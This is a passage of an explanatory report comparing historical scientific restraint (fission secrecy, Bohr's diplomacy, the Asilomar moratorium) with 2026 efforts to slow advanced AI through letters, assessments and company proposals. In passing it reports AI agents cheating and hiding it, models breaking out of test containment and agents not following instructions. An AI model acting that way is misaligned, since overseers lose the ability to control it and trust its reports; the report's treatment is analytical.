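Within weeks the system covered all American research on fission. In 1941 it held back two papers on the discovery of plutonium (APS News, 2024). The *Physical Review* printed them in 1946. Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan still received credit despite the delay, since they shared a Nobel Prize in 1951 for work that included the discovery.

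Breit was much less famous than Bohr, and he succeeded mainly because authors who wanted to publish had to go through an editor. The war also helped him persuade people. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The government contributed very little. When Szilard had asked its uranium committee for help in April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

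The physicists were restricting publication, though, not research. Many of them wanted the United States to build a bomb before Germany did, and secrecy served that purpose. Wellerstein told Grace that the review system gradually turned into the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the US bomb program. The system's founders didn't foresee that Soviet physicists would notice that well-known American names had vanished from the journals and infer that a secret project existed. MIRI's *New report* (2015), from an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may not have mattered much, since the project fell far behind for other reasons.

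### Bohr's appeals to governments

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943. He had thought nobody could build a bomb during the war, but British officials showed him that the project was well advanced. He joined it and soon became more concerned with what would happen afterward. In *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, Finn Aaserud describes Bohr's plan to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it. Bohr hoped this would preserve enough trust for the allies to negotiate international control after the war. He reasoned that "any temporary advantage, however great" might be worth less than lasting security.

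Bohr's reputation got him meetings with both leaders of the wartime alliance within four months, arranged through a Supreme Court justice, the British ambassador and the president of the Royal Society. Winston Churchill saw him on May 16, 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings, and spent much of the meeting discussing other matters with his science adviser. Franklin Roosevelt was friendlier on August 26 and promised to raise the subject with Churchill.

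In September, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the suggestion that the world should be told about the atomic bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944) records that they also ordered inquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". The US State Department later published the text with dots in place of that clause. Churchill wrote to his adviser that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". He was suspicious partly because of the international friendships that made Bohr a natural messenger. A Soviet physicist had invited Bohr to Moscow, but Bohr had declined and had written his reply with the help of the British secret service.

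Bohr had more success with other scientists. Wellerstein (2012), in *What Bohr told Beria*, sees Bohr's thinking clearly in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely drafted for the State Department. The report proposed that an international authority take charge of the dangerous stages of atomic work and leave the safe ones to individual countries. The plan relied partly on "denaturing", which meant adding another isotope to reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists criticized this as impractical, and they turned out to be right.

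President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. In December 1946 the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission adopted his version by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan also needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet Union had a veto there. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had begun a crash program to build his own bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

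Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, each sufficient on its own. The Americans and Soviets distrusted each other, and by the middle of 1946 the US administration had lost whatever hope it had in the plan. Atomic scientists had campaigned hard for international control and had won great public respect. But Truman and a few people around him made the decisions, and the scientists could do little more than object when he appointed Baruch.

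Bohr continued to lobby American officials in private. On June 9, 1950, he published his *Open Letter to the United Nations*, which quoted his wartime memoranda and called for "an open world" where every country could see what the others were doing. North Korea invaded the South sixteen days later. Bohr is an odd model for scientists who want to make joint public statements, because he stayed out of two prominent ones. He refused to join the Stockholm Appeal, a mass petition against nuclear weapons in 1950, because he thought full exchange of information had to come first. Five years later he decided not to sign the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, a warning about nuclear war from eleven prominent intellectuals, most of them scientists.

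Bohr's prestige got him meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt and helped him influence the scientists who designed the first American plan for international control. But it was not enough to get either leader to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb in advance, and it did not delay the bomb or prevent an arms race. Nobody knows whether his approach would have worked if the two leaders had tried it, though Gromyko's recollection gives little reason to think so.

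### The biologists' moratorium

Biologists had more control over their problem. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. His work used DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumors. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the virus's genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg put off the next experiments because he couldn't be certain they were safe. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) credits the planned experiments of two graduate students in Berg's laboratory, Janet Mertz and John Morrow, with provoking both the fear and the excitement about recombinant DNA.

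By the summer of 1973 other researchers, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Scientists at that year's Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to investigate the hazards. They were divided over whether to make this first appeal public, and that vote passed by a much narrower majority.

The academy turned to Berg, whose committee published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in *Science* in July 1974. The committee asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new abilities to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Other work could continue, but they warned scientists not to undertake experiments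 on animal DNA "lightly". The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on potential risks and had few data. At least four of them were already doing recombinant DNA research, so they would share the sacrifice they were asking for.

Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that it was "universally observed". It was easy to observe because it covered a small part of a new field, and the signatories had proposed an international meeting for early the next year, so nobody had to give up a line of research for long. Time's *Doomsday* reports that researchers had been asking for plasmids, the small loops of DNA used to carry genes into bacteria. Some were planning the kind of tumor virus experiment that Berg had given up, so he and Cohen had some idea of what other laboratories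 intended.

### Disagreement at Asilomar

The promised meeting took place from February 24 to 27, 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, including 21 from the press, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*. The organizers and their session chairmen chose the invitees, who were mainly experts on the hazards of recombinant DNA research and people doing or planning it.

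Two Nobel laureates in the room opposed them. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the Berg letter but now wanted the moratorium to end without new restrictions. Joshua Lederberg, a pioneer of bacterial genetics, feared that guidelines would harden into law. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that they could be sued if someone got hurt.

The organizers drafted a statement that night, and on the last day the participants debated it section by section, amended it and voted by a show of hands. Berg and his colleagues reported "nearly unanimous acceptance" of the recommendations. This agreement followed an argument among invited specialists and covered procedure more than danger. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) conceded that their assessments of the risks might differ.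 They proposed matching the strictness of containment to the estimated risk and revising both as scientists learned more. Someone who expected the danger to prove imaginary could accept this, because the rules would then loosen.

Containment had four levels, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to airlocks and compulsory showers. The participants also wanted bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The later government rules defined one grade of such bacteria, of which only one in 100 million should survive outside. A milliliter of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so spilling one milliliter would leave about ten survivors and spilling ten liters would leave about 100,000. Because larger spills would leave more survivors, the participants agreed to put off any experiment with more than ten liters of culture that could make a harmful product. They also deferred work with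 toxin genes and with DNA from highly dangerous germs.

### How the rules became binding

The show of hands at Asilomar bound no one, including the scientists who were there. In 1974, Berg's committee had asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to set up an advisory committee, and the agency issued detailed guidelines in the summer of 1976. Because the NIH funded the vast majority of American work on recombinant DNA, it could punish violations by withholding grants, even from scientists who agreed with Watson that the danger was imaginary.

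This power did not extend to companies that paid for their own research, so they could choose whether to comply. Few had much at stake in 1975, when the technique had no practical application, but that was already changing. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method during the moratorium, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The participants at Asilomar had predicted serious long-term problems from large-scale use of the technique in industry, medicine and agriculture, but put off dealing with them.

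The public was absent too, apart from the reporters. Sheldon Krimsky, in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), and Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), criticized the organizers for treating gene splicing as a problem of laboratory safety. The agenda left out biological weapons and the question of who should decide whether such research was worth doing. This narrow agenda made agreement easier and let scientists keep control of the outcome. People who lived near the laboratories soon demanded a say. Congress passed no law, but in 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, adopted its own ordinance after months of public argument.

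Within a few years, experience had shown that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines. Watson's opinion of the risk has held up well. The episode is good evidence that scientists can organize a short pause and accept rules enforced by a funder, but weaker evidence that they could hold back something valuable for years, since they never had to do that.

### Six conditions for restraint

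The episodes differ in six ways that could explain why restraint sometimes held.

| Condition | Fission papers, 1939 | Fission papers, 1940 | Control of the bomb, 1944–46 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of laboratories | A few groups in several countries | A few groups, mostly in the US | Rival national programs | Few, mostly academic |
| Degree of agreement | Broad, but Joliot refused | Broad, with Fermi reluctant | Wide support among atomic scientists | Nearly unanimous on rules, divided on risk |
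| Gatekeeper | None that could bind the French | Journal editors | Security Council, with a Soviet veto | NIH |
| Cost of waiting | Lost credit and funding | Small, as authors kept their priority | Military weakness | A delay of months |
| Commercial stakes | Hopes for nuclear power | Minor | Minor beside military ones | Just beginning |
| Government interest | Slight | Slight, though war was near | Intense | Mainly as a funder |
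| Did restraint hold? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Four episodes are too few to show exactly how much each of the six conditions mattered, and the fission episodes involved many of the same people. Still, the degree of agreement matches the results poorly. A 10–0 vote in 1946 achieved nothing, while restraint held in 1940 despite Fermi's objections and in 1975 despite Watson's and Lederberg's. The presence of a gatekeeper matches the results best, since restraint held only where some body could block a paper or a grant without the consent of the people who disagreed.

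The number of laboratories matters most when there is no such body. If each laboratory independently has a 90% chance of keeping a voluntary promise, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.9ⁿ, or 59% for five laboratories and 12% for twenty. Joliot could publish in 1939, and Stalin could build a bomb, without anyone's permission. Dissenters can defeat an agreement, however eminent its supporters, but only if they can act without a gatekeeper's approval.

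Unity among scientists did help create gatekeepers. Breit needed the cooperation of editors and leading physicists, and the NIH would have found it harder to write rules that most biologists rejected. In both cases, though, a large majority was enough. It also helped that scientists lost little by waiting and had no commercial or military reasons to refuse. Bohr faced governments that thought waiting might endanger their security, and scientific agreement alone could not have changed that.

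### The same conditions in AI

AI in 2026 meets few of these conditions. A handful of companies build the most capable models, which should make coordination easier, but open weights let many others run and modify models that are nearly as good. Zaidi and Dafoe noted in 2021 that AI was more widely held and harder to monitor than early nuclear technology.

The laureates are split two to one. Their field is also divided, though more than half of the researchers in the November survey wanted to slow or stop the most advanced work. Berg had broader agreement by the end of his conference, but he didn't have it at the start.

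The lack of a gatekeeper is a bigger obstacle. Leading AI companies don't need research grants or a journal's approval, and LeCun's company raised €1 billion in a day. The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles were written where the biologists had met, but had no funder to enforce them. Governments could fill the role. The US restrictions in June on foreign access to two Anthropic models show that a government can control access to a model that stays on its maker's computers. It could not control access to weights that a company has already published.

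An AI company that pauses alone may also lose its customers to a rival, and patients may wait longer for treatments that AI could help discover, whereas a biologist who paused in 1974 risked losing a few months. Gene splicing had no products when Berg asked for a pause, but AI companies already sell theirs around the world, and their investors expect much more.

Governments' interest in AI now resembles their interest in the atomic bomb in 1944 more than their interest in recombinant DNA in 1975. American companies and officials talk about reaching advanced AI before China, and Canada presents even its funding of Bengio's safety research as a matter of national independence. Bengio has the kind of access that Bohr had. He briefed the UN Security Council this autumn, and Hinton has addressed US senators.

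LeCun's dissent matters less than Joliot's did. Joliot ran one of the two laboratories that had measured the neutrons, so his refusal was enough to defeat the plan. LeCun doesn't run any of the companies that build the leading language models, so they would be just as free to continue if he changed his mind.

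## Open letters, scientific reports and appeals by company heads

LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio, so the founders cannot issue a unanimous warning. Since 2023 Hinton and Bengio have instead signed a series of open letters with others who share their fears. Bengio has also led two scientific reports whose contributors include people without those fears. In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies, who unlike professors could order a slowdown, also began calling for one.

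### What the open letters asked for

The organizers of an open letter write a text and then look for people who accept it. Those who disagree don't sign, so the signatures show how many people hold a view but not what share of the field they represent.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on March 22, 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for a government moratorium if the companies didn't agree to one quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. Bengio signed the letter. Hinton, who still worked for Google, did not, and LeCun said he disagreed with its premise.

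The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures, but there was a good deal of disagreement over it. The first paper it cites, on the dangers of language models, is by Gebru, Mitchell and two colleagues, who promptly rejected the letter. Nine days after the letter's publication, Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained what the organizers meant by a pause, but warned that the signatories might not share this interpretation. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, nobody adopted the proposal and research continued.

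The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 was much easier to sign because its one sentence called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority without proposing any specific action. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who thereby acknowledged that their industry might endanger humanity.

Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 a group of scientists asked countries to create authorities to respond to AI incidents and, eventually, an international body. A year later, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called for binding international "red lines" on dangerous uses of AI, according to CoinGeek.

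In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a new statement. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", CyberScoop reported. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement had more than 50,000 signatures by November, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, and the Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015.

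Disagreement among experts normally gives governments a reason to delay restrictions, but under this wording it would keep the ban in force. Hinton and Bengio could help prolong the ban by saying that superintelligence is unsafe, even if LeCun said it was safe. If "broad consensus" meant agreement among 90% of researchers, a minority of slightly more than 10% could keep the ban in place. The signatories didn't say who would measure the consensus, or how anyone could prove a system safe without building it.

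### The employees' letter and the containment letter

On July 28, 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work. They wanted governments to be able to slow AI later if necessary, but as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they weren't asking anyone to slow down yet.

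A copy of the signatory list for *Pacing the Frontier* shows 867 names and 267 anonymous entries on the first day. By August it had 1,324 signatories, according to the software developer Simon Willison. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. None of the laureates signed, because the letter was for company employees.

The full text appears in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi. He also reprints a rough estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Many employees work in sales or administration and may never have considered signing, so these figures don't show that everyone who didn't sign disagreed.

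OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This support makes the letter stronger evidence that the companies would accept some kind of coordination, but a weaker guide to what employees would say without their employers' approval.

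On October 13, more than 400 members of the scientific community, including Hinton and Bengio, published a letter about AI containment. Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that they want an international body to set standards for containing AI models and keep a record of failures. Companies would have to report every security incident in which containment failed, and the reports would eventually become public.

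This request fits LeCun's diagnosis of the Hugging Face attack better than the others do, because a public record of failures would help engineers design better enclosures. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is science fiction could still support the request. Nichols names Hinton and Bengio among the signatories but not LeCun.

| Letter | Request | Signatures | Laureates who signed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
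| March 2023 | Pause training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 | Bengio | No pause |
| May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | More than 350 at launch | Hinton, Bengio | Heads of leading companies acknowledged the risk |
| October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support | 134,015 | Hinton, Bengio | No ban |
| July 2026 | US support for tools to slow AI if necessary | 1,134 at launch | None (company staff only) | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
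| October 2026 | An international body to set containment standards and record failures | More than 400 | Hinton, Bengio | Too recent to judge |

Later requests were not always more specific. The pause letter specified a model and a number of months, while the later call for a ban didn't define superintelligence. But the organizers became clearer about who should act. They addressed every laboratory in the world in March 2023 and a single government in July 2026, and the scientists who wrote in October described the body they wanted and the records it should keep.

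### Why vague letters attract more signatures

A letter's organizers have to choose between saying more and getting more people to sign. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the people they approach would accept any one claim, and that each person judges the claims independently. A letter with one claim could then get signatures from 80% of them, a letter with five claims from about 33% (0.8⁵), and a letter with ten from about 11%. In reality, someone who accepts one warning about AI is likely to accept the next, so the share falls more slowly, but every extra claim still gives somebody a reason to refuse.

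Nate Soares of the AI safety institute MIRI thought the employees had given up too much. In comments reprinted by Zvi Mowshowitz, he objected to the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of models that sometimes break out of test environments, while many signatories meant machines that could wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought the organizers were right to use it, because they had got about as much agreement as anyone could from so many senior people.

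Soares has a point, because a government can't tell from such a letter how large a danger the signatories have in mind. But the employees asked only for preparation, which makes sense for a wide range of dangers. The ambiguity would matter more if they had asked for something as drastic as a ten-year halt, which someone who signed out of concern about hacking would have little reason to support.

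### How the International AI Safety Report deals with disagreement

People who disagree can contribute to the same scientific report, because they are describing evidence rather than making a demand. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, world leaders called for a shared assessment of advanced AI. The British government started the project, with Bengio as chair. His team published an interim version in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and another in February 2026.

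The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists 96 contributors. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated members of its advisory panel. The 2026 edition lists more than 100 experts. The United States had a nominee in 2025 but is not among the countries listed in 2026.

A team of more than 30 people wrote the chapters of the second edition, and outside specialists commented on early drafts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The advisory panel, senior researchers, companies and civil society organizations then reviewed the combined text. The writers and the chair used the comments they thought appropriate. No government or company could veto a sentence, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the result. The writers do not recommend policies.

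The senior advisers to both editions include Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also several people who do not appear alarmed about extinction. Among them are Daron Acemoglu; Thomas Dietterich, who objected to the 2023 survey's emphasis on doom; and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticizing predictions of superintelligence. LeCun is not listed as a contributor to either edition, although Meta, where he worked until late 2025, reviewed both.

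The International AI Safety Report usually handles disputes by describing the range of opinion. The 2025 edition says that some experts consider a loss of control over AI in the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and some think it only modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition says that AI progress until 2030 could plausibly level off, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically, which both LeCun and Hinton could accept.

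The phrase "some experts" is accurate, but it could mean 5% of the field or half of it. Surveys provide percentages but little information about people's reasons. The 2026 report added scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute in an effort to be more precise.

Members of the advisory panel for *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) could ask for their objections to be printed. The report includes a page headed "Differing views", where Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, complained that the tone was "excessively negative". He feared that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. The two later editions list no such page in their contents, perhaps only because nobody asked for one. The 2025 edition states that its contributors still disagree on several questions, "minor and major".

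According to the interim report, experts often differ about the risks because they have different expectations of what society will do to limit them, how well those efforts will work and how fast AI will improve. This explanation fits the dispute between LeCun and Bengio over whether people will have time to correct failures.

Computer Weekly began its story on the interim report by saying that experts disagreed. When a team carefully records disagreement, reporters can make it the headline, whereas the organizers of an open letter can advertise how many people signed.

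The reports also go out of date quickly. The 2025 text was finished on December 5, 2024, and before it came out OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were much better than any before. Bengio added a note under his own name admitting that he was among the experts who had recently thought one of the results out of reach. In February 2026 his team wrote that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, but that figure was far out of date by the end of the year.

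### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the panel's FAQ. The secretary-general recommended 40 of them, 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two from any country. The assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve for three years, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. In March they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

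The members include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian. Not all are computer scientists; Mark Coeckelbergh is a philosopher, and Sonia Livingstone studies children's use of digital media. LeCun is not a member. The panel is not allowed to consider military uses of AI, which leaves out one of the main reasons governments give for not slowing AI development.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026, states that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. It found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already don't. It also calls open-source AI a "critical pillar" of modern technology that helps poorer countries adapt models to their own needs. This is close to LeCun's view, but the report adds that nobody can withdraw such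 a model after its release.

Members broadly agreed with the report but did not have to endorse every point. Their mandate includes documenting disagreements among scientists, but the report does not identify which members disagreed about what.

The panel's findings on control agree with those of the International AI Safety Report, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the two are not independent. At least five of the panel's 40 members, including Bengio, also contributed to the report's 2025 edition, and the panel cites the 2026 edition.

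### Whether Bengio can be a neutral chair

Bengio now leads or co-leads both assessments while campaigning for a slowdown and running an organization that is trying to build safer AI. A reader could reasonably ask whether someone with such firm opinions can summarize the evidence fairly.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of the UN panel in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, without naming him. They say the panel smoothed over its disagreements and emphasized catastrophic risk over the harms existing systems already cause. They think these priorities match the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but point out that nobody has explained how the panel chose its topics.

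Tucker and colleagues also want detailed funding information. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. Germany has also promised money to LawZero. There is no evidence that this affected the panel's findings, but a published declaration of each member's interests would make any influence easier to judge.

The panel has some safeguards. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, although Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations. The UN does not review or approve the findings, whereas governments approve the summaries of the main international climate reports line by line. Bengio said policy recommendations would politicize the panel's work and "pollute" it, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026).

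The criticism that the panel neglected present harms is only partly convincing. Its members wrote separate chapters on economic effects, human rights, and culture and child safety. They also wrote at length about languages that AI handles poorly and about chatbots that have harmed vulnerable people.

A chair probably has more influence over the choice of subjects than over individual facts, which many reviewers check. The 2025 International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition left these out to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, the risks that most concern Bengio. His team said it had consulted widely and wanted to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. This division of labor was sensible, but it depends on the UN panel giving the other subjects enough attention, which Tucker and colleagues dispute.

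Excluding everyone with strong public views would disqualify all three laureates and many other leading researchers. It would also not remove bias, since people can have strong opinions without publishing them. It would be better to let members publish dissents, as the interim report did in 2024, and to state how many contributors hold each view. Bengio's reputation for alarm even makes some findings more credible. When a report he oversees includes the finding that some experts think a loss of control is implausible, readers have little reason to suspect him of inventing those experts.

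### The company heads call for a slowdown

Amodei's appeal in September 2026 may have been more important than another thousand signatures on an open letter, because company heads can delay their own models, while scientists who write letters and reports have to persuade someone else to act.

Amodei called for a slowdown in advanced AI development, and OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk supported him, according to The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026). The call came soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon told Time that colleagues kept working even if they saw "a decent chance the whole thing just spirals out of control", in a passage Bengio later quoted.

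The company heads had been moving in this direction for some time. In July, Altman had said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an international standards body for new models, with support from Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). When Bengio addressed the UN Security Council that autumn, Altman and Amodei gave speeches that he described as very similar to his own.

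### The suspicion of self-interest

LeCun and Andrew Ng suspect company leaders of exaggerating the danger to hold back competitors. Anthropic's absence from a July 2026 letter in favor of open weights, noted by Willison, gives the suspicion some support. But three days later Anthropic wrote that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

Whether a restriction benefits a leading company depends on its form. If every developer had to spend $50 million a year on tests and paperwork, a company with sales of $20 billion would spend 0.25% of its revenue, while a new one with sales of $100 million would spend half. LeCun is right to be wary of rules like that. A limit on the capability of the best models would have the opposite effect, because the leaders would have to stop while their rivals caught up. Bengio told the Guardian, as reported by The News International, that a slowdown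 would "cost them financially". A company that asks for a limit on its own best models is therefore harder to accuse of greed than one that asks for expensive licenses.

Even so, a company can call for a slowdown to sound responsible while expecting no government to impose one. Its spending and release dates are better evidence of what it intends.

### Bengio's complaint that they could slow down now

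Bengio agrees with the company heads about the danger, but in his October essay he wrote that Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and others had often spoken about the risk "and yet have not done enough to address it". Altman had told the Security Council that "we have a choice in front of us", and Bengio replied that the heads of the big laboratories were not behaving as if they believed it.

The companies reply that none of them can afford to stop alone. In an example with invented figures, two companies each earn 5 if they move at the same pace. If only one slows down, it earns 2 and its rival earns 8. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both race, 8% if only one does and 3% if both slow down. A catastrophe would cost each company L.

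If its rival is slowing down, a company that also slows down gives up 3 and reduces the risk by five percentage points. That is worthwhile if 0.05L is greater than 3, so L must be more than 60. If its rival is racing, a company that slows down still gives up 3 but reduces the risk by only two points, so L must be more than 150. A company that puts L at 100 would therefore join an agreement but would not slow down alone. The employees described this situation when they asked for international tools.

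The example also shows why Bengio is impatient. A company can't lose more than it is worth, but a chief executive who thinks everyone might die should put L far above 150 and slow down whatever the others do. The argument's weak point is its assumption that one company slowing down alone would reduce the risk by two points. If the rival took over that company's customers and researchers and built the same systems a little later, the risk would stay at 10%, and no value of L would justify acting alone. If the rival were also more careless, the risk could rise. Bengio and the company heads therefore disagree mainly about how much one company could reduce the risk by slowing down alone.

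One recent case partly supports him. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company's safety chief said had fallen short in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). A leading company can evidently hold back a product without an international agreement. But withholding one model that failed its tests is a much smaller step than slowing research on its successors.

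Bengio also became less optimistic about governments that autumn. In September he told the Guardian that they were close to moving as quickly as they had early in the pandemic. By October he no longer expected enough regulation in time, even though the companies were asking for it. That left the companies themselves to act, or the employees he was urging to leave.

### A limit that the companies could measure

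At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

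Such an agreement needs a measure that everyone accepts. They suggested perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct tokens in a three-token text, its perplexity is 4. This means its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a value that no model could go below without approval. The measure is attractive because it takes little compute to calculate, and laboratories have tracked it for years.

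On December 4 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he doubted that the measure would be adequate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could make a model slightly worse at predicting the test text without making it any less able to write software or break into a network.

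Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Bengio blames this kind of training for teaching agents to cheat and hide it. Companies could therefore respect the limit and still build more dangerous systems, unless the agreement also covered what models can do after they have learned to predict text.

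## What lawmakers and governments did with divided advice

A company can drop its own limits, so a lasting limit needs a government to enforce it. Officials have heard both sides of the laureates' dispute since 2023. Disagreement among experts can leave officials too unsure to act, or give those who never wanted to act a respectable excuse. It is hard for outsiders to tell which has happened, but the timing of officials' decisions can help. If officials held the same position before the experts spoke, or changed it while the experts stayed equally divided, the disagreement probably doesn't explain what they did.

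Skeptical scientists gave California's governor some political cover for a 2024 veto that he had other reasons to issue. US officials don't seem to have needed such cover when they rejected international controls on AI in September 2026.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, along with expensive modified versions of them. No model then on the market was known to meet those thresholds.

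Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Examples included a biological weapon that killed large numbers of people and a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

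If a violation led to deaths or serious damage, the attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a $100 million model.

Wiener softened the bill in August 2024 after requests from Anthropic and others. He removed the new regulator and the criminal penalties. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that they had done so. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed it.

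### How the scientists entered the debate

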